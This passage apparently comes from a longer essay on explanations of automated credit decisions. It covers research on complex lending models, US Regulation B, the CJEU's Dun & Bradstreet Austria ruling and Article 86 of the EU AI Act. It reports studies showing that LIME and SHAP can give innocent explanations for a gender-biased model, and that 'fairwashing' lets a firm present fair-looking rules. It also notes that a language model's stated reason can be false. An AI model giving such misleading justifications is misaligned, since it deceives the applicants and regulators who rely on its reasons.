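In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess use a theoretical model to examine a stricter rule, under which lenders may use only algorithms simple enough for the regulator to understand completely. The alternative is to allow complex algorithms and learn a few things about them. The model assumes that the lender's aims differ somewhat from the regulator's, and that the regulator can learn only a limited amount about the lender's algorithm. Under these assumptions, the stricter rule is inefficient if the difference in aims is limited and the complex algorithms predict sufficiently better.

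They also tested this on consumer lending. Complex models did better than simple, fully transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards, as long as the regulator used explanation tools suited to its concern.

The condition is important because Blattner, Nelson and Spiess find that regulating a model by its average behavior is generally inefficient. Suppose a summary correctly reports that income and debts matter most across all applicants. The model could still be treating seasonal workers in one region badly, and the summary would not show it because they are too few to affect the average. The researchers recommend looking directly for harms that the lender has an incentive to ignore, such as racial disparities or too many mistaken refusals.

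Their argument is about how a regulator should supervise a whole model, whereas Regulation B concerns a letter to one applicant. The regulation also doesn't require simple models, so it would cause the harm they describe only if lenders responded by replacing a better model with one that was easier to explain.

### Acceptable reasons from a biased model

If lenders keep their complex models, the notices can be no better than the tools that produce them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, can give innocent explanations for a discriminatory model. One of their models decided loan applications by the applicant's gender, but the tools often gave repayments relative to income as the main reason. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. Both tools rely partly on a model's outputs for artificial applicants, which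 may differ from its outputs for real ones.

Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues found a related problem in *Fairwashing* (2019). Many sets of simple rules can nearly reproduce a complex model's decisions, and some look fairer than the model. Someone free to choose among them can present a set that looks fair and matches the model's decisions for most applicants. The judges Jerome Frank described had much the same freedom in choosing their premises.

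These experiments show that lenders could do this, not that any do. A lender that deliberately used such methods would violate Regulation B, because the stated reasons wouldn't be the factors its model used. But an applicant would have no way to find out, because he sees only one letter with a sensible reason in it, just as he would if the model were fair.

Someone with access to the decisions could detect the gender bias without any explanation by comparing the approval rates of similar men and women. Examining outcomes is a better test for such discrimination than reading reasons. The notices are more useful for other purposes, such as helping an applicant discover that the bank has the wrong figure for his debts.

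A language model would make compliance even harder. The commentary covers scoring systems and people who review files, and a language model is not quite either. The bank couldn't safely copy the model's "reason" field into the letter, since that field can be false even when the decision is sound. Limiting the schema to the listed reasons would make this worse, because a model that had used some other factor would have to pick the closest entry, which Regulation B doesn't allow.

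### The European right to an explanation

European law doesn't give lenders a list of reasons. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what that phrase means in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

A phone company had refused a contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation seemed to describe a different assessment from the one behind the refusal. As with the contrived reason in the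 census case, the problem came to light only because the explanation could be compared with something else, in this case the refusal itself.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that produce the same value. The expert also thought the firm should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

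In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the firm used. If the real assessment gave a different result from the one she received, the firm must explain how it arrived at the real result.

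The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank might tell the roofer that it would have approved his loan if his repayments had taken up 30% of his income instead of 45%. This is more useful than "excessive obligations" because it includes a direction and an amount. It also doesn't depend on which other applicants the bank compares him with. But a longer work history might also have got him the loan, and the bank can choose which change to mention.

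Such a statement is easy to understand, but the roofer can't easily check it without access to the model. With the expert's package, CK could have checked the calculation but might not have understood it.

The ruling partly addresses this by requiring a company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. But nobody has to check an explanation that the applicant accepts, so a false one that sounds reasonable will probably go unchecked.

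The right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, but the CJEU reads this broadly. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank can't avoid the duty just by having its loan officer follow the score every time.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that also covers decisions in which humans play a larger part. Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, applies when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main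 elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little to the GDPR when a score has effectively decided the case.

| | Regulation B | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Credit refusals and similar actions, by people or software | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Significant decisions based on output from a listed high-risk system |
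| Content | Principal reasons, taken from the factors actually used | Procedure and principles actually applied, including which personal data | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision |
| Form | Specific reasons, with an optional sample list | Concise and intelligible, so a formula alone is not enough | Clear and meaningful, with no set list |
| Timing | Within 30 days, or on request | On request | On request |

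Of the three, only Article 86 expressly requires an explanation of the software's role. If the bank's model recommended refusal and the loan officer agreed, she would have to describe the recommendation and the main elements of her decision. An American notice could list just "excessive obligations" if debts were a principal reason.

As the legislation is written, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. Sozialministerium (2025), a guide from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave that date before the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main obligations for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, according to the law firm Cobalt. But the amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European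 Commission's *Article 86* shows, so it keeps the Act's general starting date.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that credit assessment is already on the list that Article 86 refers to, and that lawmakers postponed other provisions by name but not Article 86.

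The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, but private banks have no such deadline. If the bank is still using today's scoring model in 2028, it may not have to give the roofer an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one. A significant redesign could bring the model under the Act, even if the purpose was to make its decisions easier to explain.
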